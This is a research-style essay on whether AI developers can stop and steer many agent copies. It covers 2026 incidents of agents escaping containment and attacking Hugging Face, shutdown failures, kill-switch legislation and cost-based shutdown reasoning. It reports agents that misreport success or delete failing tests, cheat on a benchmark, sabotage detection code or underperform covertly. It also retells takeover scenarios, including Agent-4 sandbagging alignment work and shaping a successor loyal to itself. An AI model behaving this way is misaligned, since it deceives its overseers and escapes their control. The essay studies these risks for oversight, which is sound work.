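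People can stop the copies in time only if they know that the copies are going wrong, somebody has the authority to stop them, and there is a mechanism that works. If any of these is missing or comes too late, the copies continue.

### Five things a company can stop

The smallest intervention is to block a single action, as Anthropic's online monitor can do. People can also stop a run, meaning one job such as a training exercise or an evaluation, which may involve many copies. They can cancel an agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it into other systems. They can shut down every copy of one model, or a whole cluster of linked computers that may be running several models.

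| What people stop | What they need to know first | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| One action | That this action is harmful | The agent, which can try something else |
| One run | Which run is causing the harm | Other runs, which can use whatever this one left behind |
| An agent's credentials | Which credentials it has, including any it stole or made | The agent, with any access it still has |
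| All copies of a model | That this model is at fault, and where its copies are | Other models, including any it helped train |
| A whole cluster | That something in the cluster is going badly wrong | Copies on other computers |

The less people know about the cause, the more they have to shut down, and a larger shutdown usually requires more authority. An engineer can probably end her own run without asking anyone, but few would switch off a cluster used by hundreds of colleagues without first calling a senior manager, who may not answer right away.

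OpenAI intervened at several of these levels after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff ended evaluation runs and quarantined the weights of the research model mainly responsible. Earlier that month, they had revoked credentials that agents were using in a shared internal service, but agents regained internet access through the same service that day.

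Agents can also leave behind material that later agents can use. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a separate test in which another model found key material left by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential. Shutting down the earlier agents would not have removed that material.

OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that staff didn't always know this in July.

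### Two and a half hours in September

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent reached the internet during a training run that the company meant to keep offline. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

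Reports differ slightly on when the two and a half hours began. TechSpot seems to count from the person's response, while NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* counts from the alert. The wording in Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* could mean that the whole episode lasted that long. So the run continued for 150 to 168 minutes after the agent got online, and nearly 90% of that time passed after a person had started looking at the alert, whichever count is used.

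Faster detection would therefore have made little difference, because an instant alert would have saved about 15 minutes. A working automatic shutdown could have ended the run after about 15 minutes.

OpenAI had also announced a rule a month earlier that could have helped. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company's highest-priority alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The rule is sensible because nobody has to prove that something is wrong before pausing. If staff had followed it here, the run would have ended about 45 minutes after the agent got online, at least an hour and three quarters sooner than it did.

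However, the rule covers only the highest-priority alerts. Mediafax reports that when OpenAI looked for similar cases, it found that its monitor hadn't given all of them the severity the company expected. Some alerts had also counted an agent's failure to get the information it was seeking as a failure to get online. So a person can open an alert within three minutes and still not understand what has happened. Staff may also be slower to stop a run by hand if they assume it will stop automatically, though it is only a guess that this played a part.

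The delay seems to have done little harm. According to NDTV Profit, the agent sent an outside chatbot a test question and then 18 requests for help with its task. But the same delay would matter more with more agents. In two and a half hours, the hypothetical developer's 30,000 agents would run for a total of 75,000 hours, more than its 1,000 staff work in nine days.

NDTV Profit quotes OpenAI as saying that its safety case had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The monitoring did detect the attempt in this run, but detection prevents harm only if a person or mechanism then acts on it.

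### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, had a similar problem with much simpler software. On August 1, 2012, its automated system for sending orders to stock exchanges malfunctioned, and the firm lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. The firm was running the system on its own servers. Nobody had hacked it, and it had no goals of its own.

According to an October 2013 order against the firm by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of Knight's eight servers for sending trading orders. Orders reaching that server activated a function that the firm had stopped using in 2003. The function kept sending orders to the market even after earlier ones had bought or sold enough. While processing 212 small orders from customers, the system made over 4 million trades.

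Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. But the firm hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but the firm hadn't connected it to any automatic control on its overall exposure.

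Once trading began, Knight's technical staff tried to find the fault while the system was still sending orders. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made things worse because the old function then started on those servers too.

Knight's staff had tried to make a precise repair without knowing the cause of the problem. Disconnecting the whole system would have required them to know only that it was making enormous numbers of unwanted trades. The Commission faulted Knight for lacking adequate procedures for such an emergency, and the firm paid a $12 million penalty.

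Knight's losses averaged about $10 million a minute. At that rate, a delay of two and a half hours would have cost about $1.5 billion, slightly more than the threshold Apollo uses for a bounded loss of control. AI agents won't usually lose money that fast, but the harm they do may take longer to notice than a trading firm's losses. If agents are weakening a safety test, for example, their developer may see only lower costs.

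Knight had a strong reason to stop trading, since it was losing its own money and a morning without trading would have cost far less, but its staff didn't manage to stop quickly. An AI developer could have the opposite problem if it has a switch that works but would lose too much by using it.

### How dependence weakens a working switch

A company that weighs harm against cost will stop its copies if the expected harm, p × H, is greater than C, the cost of stopping them. Here p is the company's estimate of the probability that the copies will do harm, and H is the size of that harm. The company therefore stops them once p exceeds C/H.

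With the same switch, the company may stop early, late or never, depending on how much it would lose by stopping. Suppose the harm would be 100, in whatever units the company uses. If the company would lose 1 by stopping, it stops when it thinks harm is more than 1% likely. If it would lose 30, it waits until harm seems more than 30% likely. If it would lose 120, it won't stop even if it is certain of harm.

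Trust also makes a company less likely to stop, because it lowers p. Imagine an alarm that goes off in 90% of cases in which the copies are doing harm and in 1% of cases in which they aren't. Two companies hear the same alarm:

| Company's estimate before the alarm | Estimate after the alarm | Does it stop if C = 1? | Does it stop if C = 30? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48% | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | No | No |

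Both companies interpreted the alarm correctly, given what they believed beforehand. If the copies are as safe as the second company thinks, that company is right to carry on. But a long record of ordinary work wouldn't be enough to justify that much trust.

The result also depends on who would suffer the harm. If the company would bear only 40 of the 100 and ignores the rest, its threshold with C at 30 rises from 30% to 75%. A decision that makes sense for the company's shareholders can therefore be very bad for everyone else.

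Finally, C depends on how much the company has to stop. Ending one run might waste an afternoon's work, so staff can do it on a slight suspicion. If the only option is to turn off every agent, they will need much stronger evidence and may lose time looking for it.

### What a developer would lose by stopping

The available evidence suggests that C is rising. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merges, and that it led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

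Without Claude, Anthropic would not necessarily lose 90% of its output. Its engineers could write some of the code themselves, as they did until a few years ago, and some of what Claude writes is probably code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. But the engineers would be working with a large amount of code that no person wrote. Pistillo and colleagues quote a developer's warning that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". Those teams would need time to understand the changes before they could take over.

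The evidence that staff are losing skills is weaker. Engineers who direct agents all day get less practice writing code and may get slower at it. Anthropic has also halved its hiring of young employees, according to Infobae. This might make stopping the copies easier at first, because a greater share of the staff learned their jobs before coding agents existed. It would become a problem later, when those people leave and fewer younger colleagues know how to do the work without agents.

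Safety work can also come to depend on the copies. OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Such a company would have to think hard before switching off all its agents, because that might also switch off its defenses. It could reduce this risk by running the defenses on a separate model, but it would then need to trust that model during the emergency.

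Competition adds to what a company loses by pausing. Pistillo and colleagues argue that holding back on automation sacrifices more progress as more of the research process is automated, because the remaining human steps slow everything else down. They also quote a developer's expectation that an early advantage could grow "into a durable lead in AI itself". If that is right, a company that pauses for a month could lose much more than a month of work.

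Anthropic had promised to pause training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that it rolled back this commitment in February 2026. The company was concerned about what would happen if one developer paused while others went ahead. Pausing would put each company at much less of a disadvantage if its rivals paused too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also called for tools to coordinate the pace of development across companies and countries, according to Fortune (2026).

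### OpenAI's pauses

Despite these drawbacks, OpenAI stopped some of its own work several times in 2026. In one case, after a model pursued misaligned actions, OpenAI paused internal use of it and built a new monitoring system. Before bringing the model back, the company tested the new safeguards by replaying some situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. The blogger thezvi praised the decision to pause but doubted that better safeguards would fix the underlying misalignment.

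The next pause was larger. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and said that its security improvements had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring a model's work is a continuing expense, which OpenAI estimated at about 20% of the computing power the work requires.

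The September run led OpenAI to pause a second time, halting training, evaluations and any use of tools by its most capable models. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, notes that the security upgrades made after the July attack were insufficient. OpenAI also decided to start a new training run rather than resume training the model involved.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use resumed on October 1. Staff had stopped the first run 11 days earlier, on September 20. OpenAI decided to pause the rest of the work only after that, so the wider pause was probably a little shorter than 11 days.

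These cases are good evidence that a leading developer will stop valuable work. The September pause is especially relevant because it covered internal use as well as training, and because little harm had occurred. OpenAI was responding mainly to what the failure implied about its controls. It had also said publicly that it would slow or stop work it couldn't sufficiently safeguard, and it presented the August pause as an example of keeping that promise. Even thezvi, who accuses the company of serious negligence before the July attack, credits it in *What Also Happened* with responding much faster since.

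But all three pauses were partial. In August, some research continued under stronger controls. In September, staff could presumably still use less capable models, which would have limited the disruption. Neither the August nor the September pause reduced OpenAI's use of agents for long, since agents ran for far more hours per human workday in November than in mid-August.

The pauses also came after a serious incident had made the danger hard to dismiss, so they are weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if it had only a suspicion, or if stopping meant falling six months behind. Helen Toner, a former member of its board, called the August pause a positive sign and argued that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards instead of choosing a fixed delay. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that market pressure may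 affect how much time developers think is enough.

OpenAI used its agents to help end the September pause. Teams of them tried to break out of the restricted research environments and found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before restarting. It also improved its shutdown systems. The agents probably found more flaws than people would have in the same time, but using them this way means that a company might need some of its copies to decide when the others can safely run again.

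Outsiders have trouble judging whether such a pause was long enough. METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal safeguards earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed the flaws in the safeguards it was using, but the groups hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

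### Whether an unused switch is control

A train driver who has never used the emergency brake can still stop the train, and would do so if there were a car on the track. A company that has never stopped its agents may likewise be able and willing to stop them, but may not have had a problem serious enough to require it.

But suppose the company wouldn't stop the copies even if it knew they were doing serious harm, because it can't survive without them. It has the same switch, and its record looks the same as if it had never needed to use it. For Chin and colleagues, control depends on what a system will do as well as what it can do, so a switch that nobody will press doesn't count as control.

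One could object that managers who weigh the risks and keep their agents running are still exercising control, just as a person who stays in a well-paid job is still free to leave. I think this is right if they would stop were the danger greater. A company with a threshold of 30% still has some control, because it would stop for a danger it thought 50% likely. But the switch doesn't protect it from less likely dangers, some of which could be catastrophic. Once C is larger than H, no estimate of the danger would make the company stop, so the switch no longer gives it control.

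This also means a company can lose control gradually, without any change to the switch and without anyone deciding that it will no longer stop its agents. Each quarter the agents take over more of the work, and the threshold for stopping them rises a little. Managers might not notice, because they don't work out what the company would lose by stopping the agents until they have a reason to stop them.

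A developer could find out by turning off its agents for a day every few months and seeing which work continues, much as hospitals rehearse working on paper in case their computers fail. This would give it an estimate of C, keep some of its staff's skills in use, and test the mechanism, including any automatic shutdown. A one-day test would miss some problems, since a company can postpone some work for a day but not for a month. But a company that found even one day too disruptive would have reason to doubt that it could use the switch when needed.

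### The AI Kill Switch Act

In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut down those systems. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in July 2026.

The bill would also let the secretary of homeland security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* says that the bill covers companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from such a model, and that defying an emergency shutdown order could cost up to $20 million a day.

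These accounts differ somewhat on when the government could use its power. Lieu's office says it would apply to a system that "can cause" catastrophic harm, while Tom's Hardware says it would apply when a deployed model causes such harm. Officials could act before anyone got hurt under the first description, but might have to wait under the second. The second might also exclude copies that a company uses only internally, depending on what counts as "deployed."

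*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) connects the September delay with lawmakers' push for kill switches. But a government order probably wouldn't have shortened that delay, because officials would first have had to learn about the run, and three senior people would then have had to consult. The requirement to maintain a working switch would be more relevant, but only if companies also had to test it, since OpenAI's existing automatic shutdown failed.

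The power to order a stop would be more useful when a company could stop its agents but didn't want to. The government could use its own estimate of p, and could count harm to the public that the company might ignore. A fine would also make continuing more expensive. At $20 million a day, it would come to $7.3 billion in a year, about 0.5% of Anthropic's expected value. A company that thought it would lose the lead in AI by stopping might be willing to pay that, although openly defying a shutdown order would probably bring other troubles.

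U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) was introduced in the House on July 23, 2026, and referred to committee. In August, Rep. Ted Lieu argued that Congress needed to pass it before the end of the year because of the continuing attacks by AI agents (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The bill is still a proposal, and if it hasn't become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

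## Whether people can steer the copies and their successors

People steer a workforce of AI copies by setting its goal, judging whether the results serve that goal, and redirecting it when they don't. A shutdown order can halt a company's agents and prevent some accidents, but somebody still has to decide what the agents should do when they start again.

The developer with 30,000 agents could have a perfect off switch and still be unable to steer them. Suppose the developer stops every agent on the day an employee explains why the safety test asked its question ten times. Its staff must then decide how reliable they want their tests to be, find out whether the repaired tests are that reliable, and get the agents to stop trading reliability for savings. If they just restart the agents, one of them may soon weaken a different test.

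Staff can redirect today's copies with new instructions. But training mostly determines how a copy interprets those instructions and what it does when they don't cover something. A company that wants a lasting change may therefore have to train its next model differently, and agents now do much of the training work too.

### Judging work that nobody watched

People can't judge results without an honest account of them. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding-agent sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2%. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported the conversion as complete. The sessions came from a public dataset and from the research group Transluce's own work, so the rate inside a leading developer may differ. At 2%, a manager who reads 100 reports a week would get about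 two badly misleading ones and wouldn't know which they were.

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked whether AI could automate AI research and answered, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise."

An accurate report can also influence its reader. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), analysts mostly ended up with whichever method their agent had argued for.

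People may also lose track of their own projects. An employee quoted by Anthropic said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." This employee still gave the agents goals and received their results, but no longer understood the work well enough to know what to change.

### How much of the research AI leads

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI has automated each one on a scale from 0 to 5. Later writers call these levels AL0 to AL5.

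| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | People do everything |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI occasionally helps, for example by looking something up, but people work as before |
| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives it and reviews everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large parts under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together |
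| AL4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Anthropic used this scale to measure its own AI research and development. According to Mint, Claude led 26% of that work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic found no measured area at AL5, where an AI would notice a problem, decide how to solve it, and develop, test and deploy the solution itself. Since more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, roughly two thirds must have been at AL3, where people still made the decisions along the way.

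Work at AL4 also has a human supervisor, which is easy to miss in a headline. Ghaffary describes this share of the work as "driven by" Claude in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, but a person still chose the task and approved the result, at least formally.

The figure is a rough estimate. Epoch AI calls its ratings subjective. Anthropic based its estimate on internal records such as Slack messages, and had its own models do the rating. The share could also rise without people giving up any of the work they used to do, if agents take on many small projects that nobody would otherwise have started.

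Pistillo and colleagues point out that an average may hide lines of research that people only supervise. An average of 26% could mean that Claude led about a quarter of the tasks in every project, with people closely involved in all of them. It could also mean that Claude led every task in a quarter of the projects. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to flag any line of research in which AI leads every task.

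METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers a partial outside check. According to Globaia, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speedup. Most of this came from AI helping researchers. On its own, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at the company saw "signs of life". METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

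The models' research judgment is improving too. Anthropic found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked each what it would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and the best model of April 2026 won 64%. Anthropic chose moments when the researcher could have done better, so this doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than its researchers overall. But a research project consists largely of choices about what to do next, and a company that sees its agents choosing well will be tempted to leave more of those choices to them.

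### What nine agents did with one goal

In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which AI agents did nearly everything except choose the goal. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the project as a small version of a problem people may face later, when they have to train AI systems more capable than themselves.

The researchers used a weak model to stand in for the people and a stronger one to stand in for the future AI. The weak model labels training examples, getting some of them wrong, and the strong model learns from these labels. Ideally, the strong model works out what its teacher was trying to convey and doesn't copy the mistakes. The score is the share of the performance gap it recovers:

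PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak teacher's performance, C is the strong model's performance after training on correct labels, and S is its performance after training on the weak teacher's labels. For example, if W is 60% of answers correct, C is 80% and S is 70%, the strong model has recovered half the gap between W and C.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97%. In the example above, the student would get 79.4% right instead of 64.6%. The agents' work cost about $18,000.

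The comparison favors the agents somewhat. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also build on the researchers' code for the existing methods. Still, a company choosing who should work on the next such problem would care more about the cost and the result than about whether the comparison was fair.

The agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, depended on several choices made by people. The researchers picked the problem, the two models, the data and the score, and kept the correct labels where the agents couldn't reach them. They also suggested a different, rather vague starting point to each agent. Without these, all nine agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. But when the researchers prescribed a detailed way of working, the agents did worse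 than when they planned for themselves.

The agents developed their best method on data about which chatbot answers people prefer, and it carried over only partly to other tasks. It recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics but only 47% on coding, and the second-best method made coding results worse. Anthropic also tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 in its real training system and found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic's summary describes this idea as the agents' most effective method, but according to Wen and colleagues, the idea had recovered 78% of the gap, so the 97% method may not have been tested at that scale.

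The agents also cheated. On the mathematics problems, one found that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. On a coding task, an agent that was supposed to predict whether some code was correct ran the code to find out. The researchers caught these tricks and disqualified the entries.

Anthropic later gave Claude the broader task of training models to do better on public tests for common failures such as deception and flattery. The best method also worked on a model 4.5 times as large, so poor results at a larger scale aren't inevitable.

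In the first project, people could steer nine agents with little effort because a single number captured most of what they wanted, and the agents couldn't change how the researchers calculated it. Wen and colleagues expect that designing such measures will become the main bottleneck in alignment research. A company might then want agents to design the measures too. But people could catch the cheating because they had designed the test and knew what an honest solution should look like.

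### How a flaw could reach the next model

Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle" that could occur if agents with the wrong goals worked on the training or testing of their successors. Each generation would pass its misalignment to a more capable one. An earlier Apollo Research publication, *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026), gives the conditions for this kind of threat. The company must use the AI for research, and the AI must be highly capable and inclined to scheme, that is, to covertly pursue goals its developer didn't intend.

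The first two conditions clearly hold at the leading developers. The third is harder to establish, since a model that schemed successfully would look like one that wasn't scheming. The evidence for the cycle weakens with each step.

| Step | Status by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. A company uses an agent that sometimes acts against its intentions | Observed |
| 2. The company's tests fail to reveal a misaligned model | Observed with a model that researchers had made misaligned on purpose |
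| 3. Agents work on the training and testing of new models | Observed |
| 4. An agent distorts that work to protect or spread its own goals | Sabotage observed in an experiment, but use of it to shape a commercial successor is conjecture |
| 5. The successor inherits the flaw | Observed between small research models, conjecture for a commercial successor |
| 6. The flaw grows or becomes harder to detect over several generations | Conjecture |

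OpenAI's agents took the first step when they attacked Hugging Face, though an agent can misbehave during one task without having a lasting goal of its own. For the second step, Pistillo and colleagues cite "Hacker-Opus", a model that Anthropic researchers trained to be misaligned. Standard alignment tests couldn't distinguish it from ordinary models. The tests can therefore miss a misaligned model, but this doesn't show that they have missed one that became misaligned by accident.

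The third step is now routine. Agents generate and filter training data and supply some of the rewards for a new model's good answers. A developer quoted by Pistillo and colleagues has warned that its teams may "rely on model assistance for tasks that affect evaluation integrity". An agent in this position could influence a successor by tampering with the data or the rewards, doing poor work on alignment research, or making the safety tests easier.

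An Anthropic experiment from 2025 comes closest to the fourth step. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues trained a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks. When asked to help write code for detecting such cheating, the model tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Pistillo and colleagues, in discussing sabotage, cite a 2026 OpenAI incident report on "covert underperformance" in safety research tasks. Neither case shows an agent trying to give a successor its own goals.

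*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) bears on the fifth step. In one experiment, a model made to prefer owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, though nothing in them mentioned owls. Misaligned behavior could spread in the same way. But the effect depended on the two models starting from the same or very similar weights, so a company that trains a successor from scratch might avoid it. The agents could still pass on a flaw through data that openly teaches bad behavior, if nobody notices.

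Nobody has observed the sixth step. It requires an inherited flaw to survive both testing and the next round of training, which may remove the flaw by accident. A successor might also develop goals that conflict with those of the agents that trained it.

The cycle can do damage even if no agent is scheming. The sub-agent that cut the repeats in the safety test had no hidden goal, but it made it easier for a flawed successor to pass. If the company then uses that successor to improve its tests, the original mistake could lead to others. An honest mistake would probably be easier to find than sabotage, because no agent would be trying to hide it.

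### Alex at Magma

The researcher Ajeya Cotra told an early and influential version of this story in *Without Specific Countermeasures, the Easiest Path to Transformative AI Likely Leads to AI Takeover* (2022). An imaginary company called Magma trains a model called Alex to do a wide range of work on a computer. People rate Alex's work, and training makes highly rated behavior more likely.

Cotra's argument depends on the difference between good work and work that gets a good rating. If a rater dislikes bad news, Alex can get a higher rating by concealing it. When a rater catches Alex lying and marks it down, Alex may learn to be honest, or it may learn to lie only when nobody can tell. Both lessons fit the ratings equally well. Magma sees Alex's behavior improve and takes this as a sign that the training is working.

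Magma then runs many copies of Alex to do research, including research on improved versions of Alex. The copies soon work too fast for people to follow. Cotra argued that they would by then have reason to take control, for example to secure high rewards permanently or to stop people from interfering with any other goals they had developed. They could wait until they were likely to succeed. No copy has to leave Magma's computers before that point, and Magma chose to run each one.

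Cotra's forecast was conditional on companies racing one another, on this kind of training being enough to produce very capable AI, and on companies taking only fairly obvious safety measures.

Much of the setting now looks familiar. Companies train general models on ratings and other rewards, and use thousands of copies for AI research. Models have also learned to recognize tests and behave differently in them. But the leading developers have taken more precautions than Magma. They monitor their agents, publish reports of incidents, and in OpenAI's case have stopped valuable work after discovering misbehavior. As far as anyone knows, no group of copies has tried to take over its company. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the view of Cotra, who now works at METR, that Anthropic seems to have already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".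 This supports the part of her forecast about research speed, but whether models acquire motives like Alex's remains open.

### OpenBrain's internal workforce

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a more detailed forecast, written as a month-by-month story. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, keeps its best models for internal use and has each generation help build the next.

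By March 2027, OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, which do nearly all of its coding. In September, it has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. People can't follow Agent-4's internal reasoning, and neither can Agent-3, which monitors it. Agent-4 has different goals from OpenBrain. It does poor work on alignment research when good work might expose it, and it plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4 instead of the company.

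OpenBrain's researchers find evidence of this, though not proof, and somebody leaks it to the press. A committee of company leaders and government officials then has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In one ending, the committee lets the work continue and Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which gains influence throughout the government and economy and eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the committee slows down, investigates further and shuts Agent-4 off.

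The forecast has been fairly accurate about speed so far. In the story, AI raises the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by half in early 2026. The last version of Agent-1 then doubles the pace, and Agent-2 triples it in January 2027. METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic by October 2026, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, is close to this, but the comparison is only approximate because METR measured improvement in the models' abilities rather than algorithmic progress alone. thezvi puts events several months ahead of the story.

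Other details match less well. In the forecast, OpenBrain has a clear lead over its American rivals and keeps much of what it knows secret until the leak. In 2026, several companies were developing models of this kind, and both Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their research AI does. OpenAI has already paused work over incidents far less alarming than the evidence against Agent-4. The most important events in the forecast, including a hidden plan to control a successor, are set in 2027, and correctly predicting the pace of research isn't strong evidence that they will happen.

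### Losing control without a hidden plan

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) describes a risk to whole societies that doesn't require anyone to plot. It starts from the premise that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly because they depend on people to do the work. Companies need employees and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A ruler who treats all of them badly may have trouble staying in power.

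If AI does this work more cheaply, institutions will need people less. Workers lose bargaining power, and companies earn more by serving other companies run by AI. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want, as is already true of some governments with large oil revenues. Each change makes the others harder to reverse. People who have lost their income have less political influence, so they are less able to get laws passed that would restore it.

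Even if every AI stayed where its owner put it and did what its owner asked, owners who refused to replace people with AI would tend to lose business to those who replaced them. People would still have formal rights over companies and governments, but those rights would have less and less effect.

This argument is about a direction, so events can't confirm or refute it as easily as a dated forecast. It is also less closely tied to any particular developer. But something similar could happen inside a company. If its staff no longer do the research, they will find it harder to insist that it change course, and managers will have less reason to listen to them.

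### When each kind of control fails

| | Alex at Magma | OpenBrain, in the ending where work continues | Gradual Disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal ownership | Lasts until the takeover | Lasts until people lose power altogether | May never fail |
| Formal authorization | Magma approves the copies, but nobody approves the takeover | The committee approves further work, but not Agent-4's plan for Agent-5 | People or institutions approve each step |
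| Sight | Fails when research outpaces human understanding | Fails before September 2027, when people can no longer follow the models' reasoning | Declines as AI runs more of society |
| Stopping | Fails when the copies could win a conflict | Still possible when the committee votes, then lost as Agent-5 gains influence | Weakens as stopping becomes too costly for anyone alone |
| Steering | Fails in training, before Magma realizes it | Fails when Agent-4 shapes its successor | Fails gradually as institutions stop needing people |

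In the first two accounts, people lose the ability to steer the copies while they can still stop them. For some time after training goes wrong, Magma could still switch Alex off, and OpenBrain's committee could do the same with Agent-4. A working switch gives a company time to recover only if somebody finds a convincing reason to use it. In the third account, plenty of people may know the reason and still be unable to bear the consequences of acting on it.

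### What people still decide

One reply to these stories is that people still choose the direction of research and decide which models to release. Anthropic considers a version of this objection to its own account of how fast AI is advancing. The objection is that choosing problems matters more than all the work Claude has taken over. Anthropic answers that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. This may be a good answer about speed, but people could still steer a company that makes progress quickly if they choose where it is going and can tell whether it is getting there.

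Shortly before OpenBrain's vote, its leaders also set the priorities and had the final say, but they could no longer check what their agents told them. So we can't conclude that a company is in control just because people make its big decisions. Better evidence would be cases in which people rejected their agents' recommendations, confirmed for themselves that they were right to do so, and got the agents to do something else. Researchers did roughly this when they disqualified the cheating entries in the weak-to-strong project.

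People might also lose track of what the research is aiming for. Pistillo and colleagues worry that once agents set research priorities, staff may not know which goals the agents are pursuing. For example, an agent could favor designs that will be harder to monitor and give good technical reasons for them.

### Who allocates the computing power

Another reply is that research needs chips, and people allocate the chips. Testing an idea on a large model takes a lot of computing power. Pistillo and colleagues quote a leading researcher's guess that a company with all the world's most brilliant people and a hundredth of the computing power would probably make less progress than companies do today. In *AI 2027*, 300,000 copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, do the work of about 15 million researchers, but OpenBrain's algorithmic progress speeds up only about 50 times because the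 copies are short of chips for experiments.

A company that controls its chips can therefore slow one line of research or favor another. Mint reports that in one week of July 2026, about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research went to safety, as did about 12% of the portion used for AI-driven research. Managers could presumably raise those shares if they found them too low. But outsiders have to take the figures largely on trust. METR had planned to verify how much computing power went to safety, but Pistillo and colleagues report that this check was dropped partway through its assessment.

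Controlling the budget is a fairly crude way to steer AI agents. A government can decide how much to spend on medical research and still know little about what the researchers do with the money. Companies also let agents use some computing power without asking, and Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report how much. More importantly, an agent that wanted to influence its successor might need hardly any chips of its own, because the company would already be paying for the training run and the agent would only have to change what went into it.

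### Whether the flaw would stay hidden

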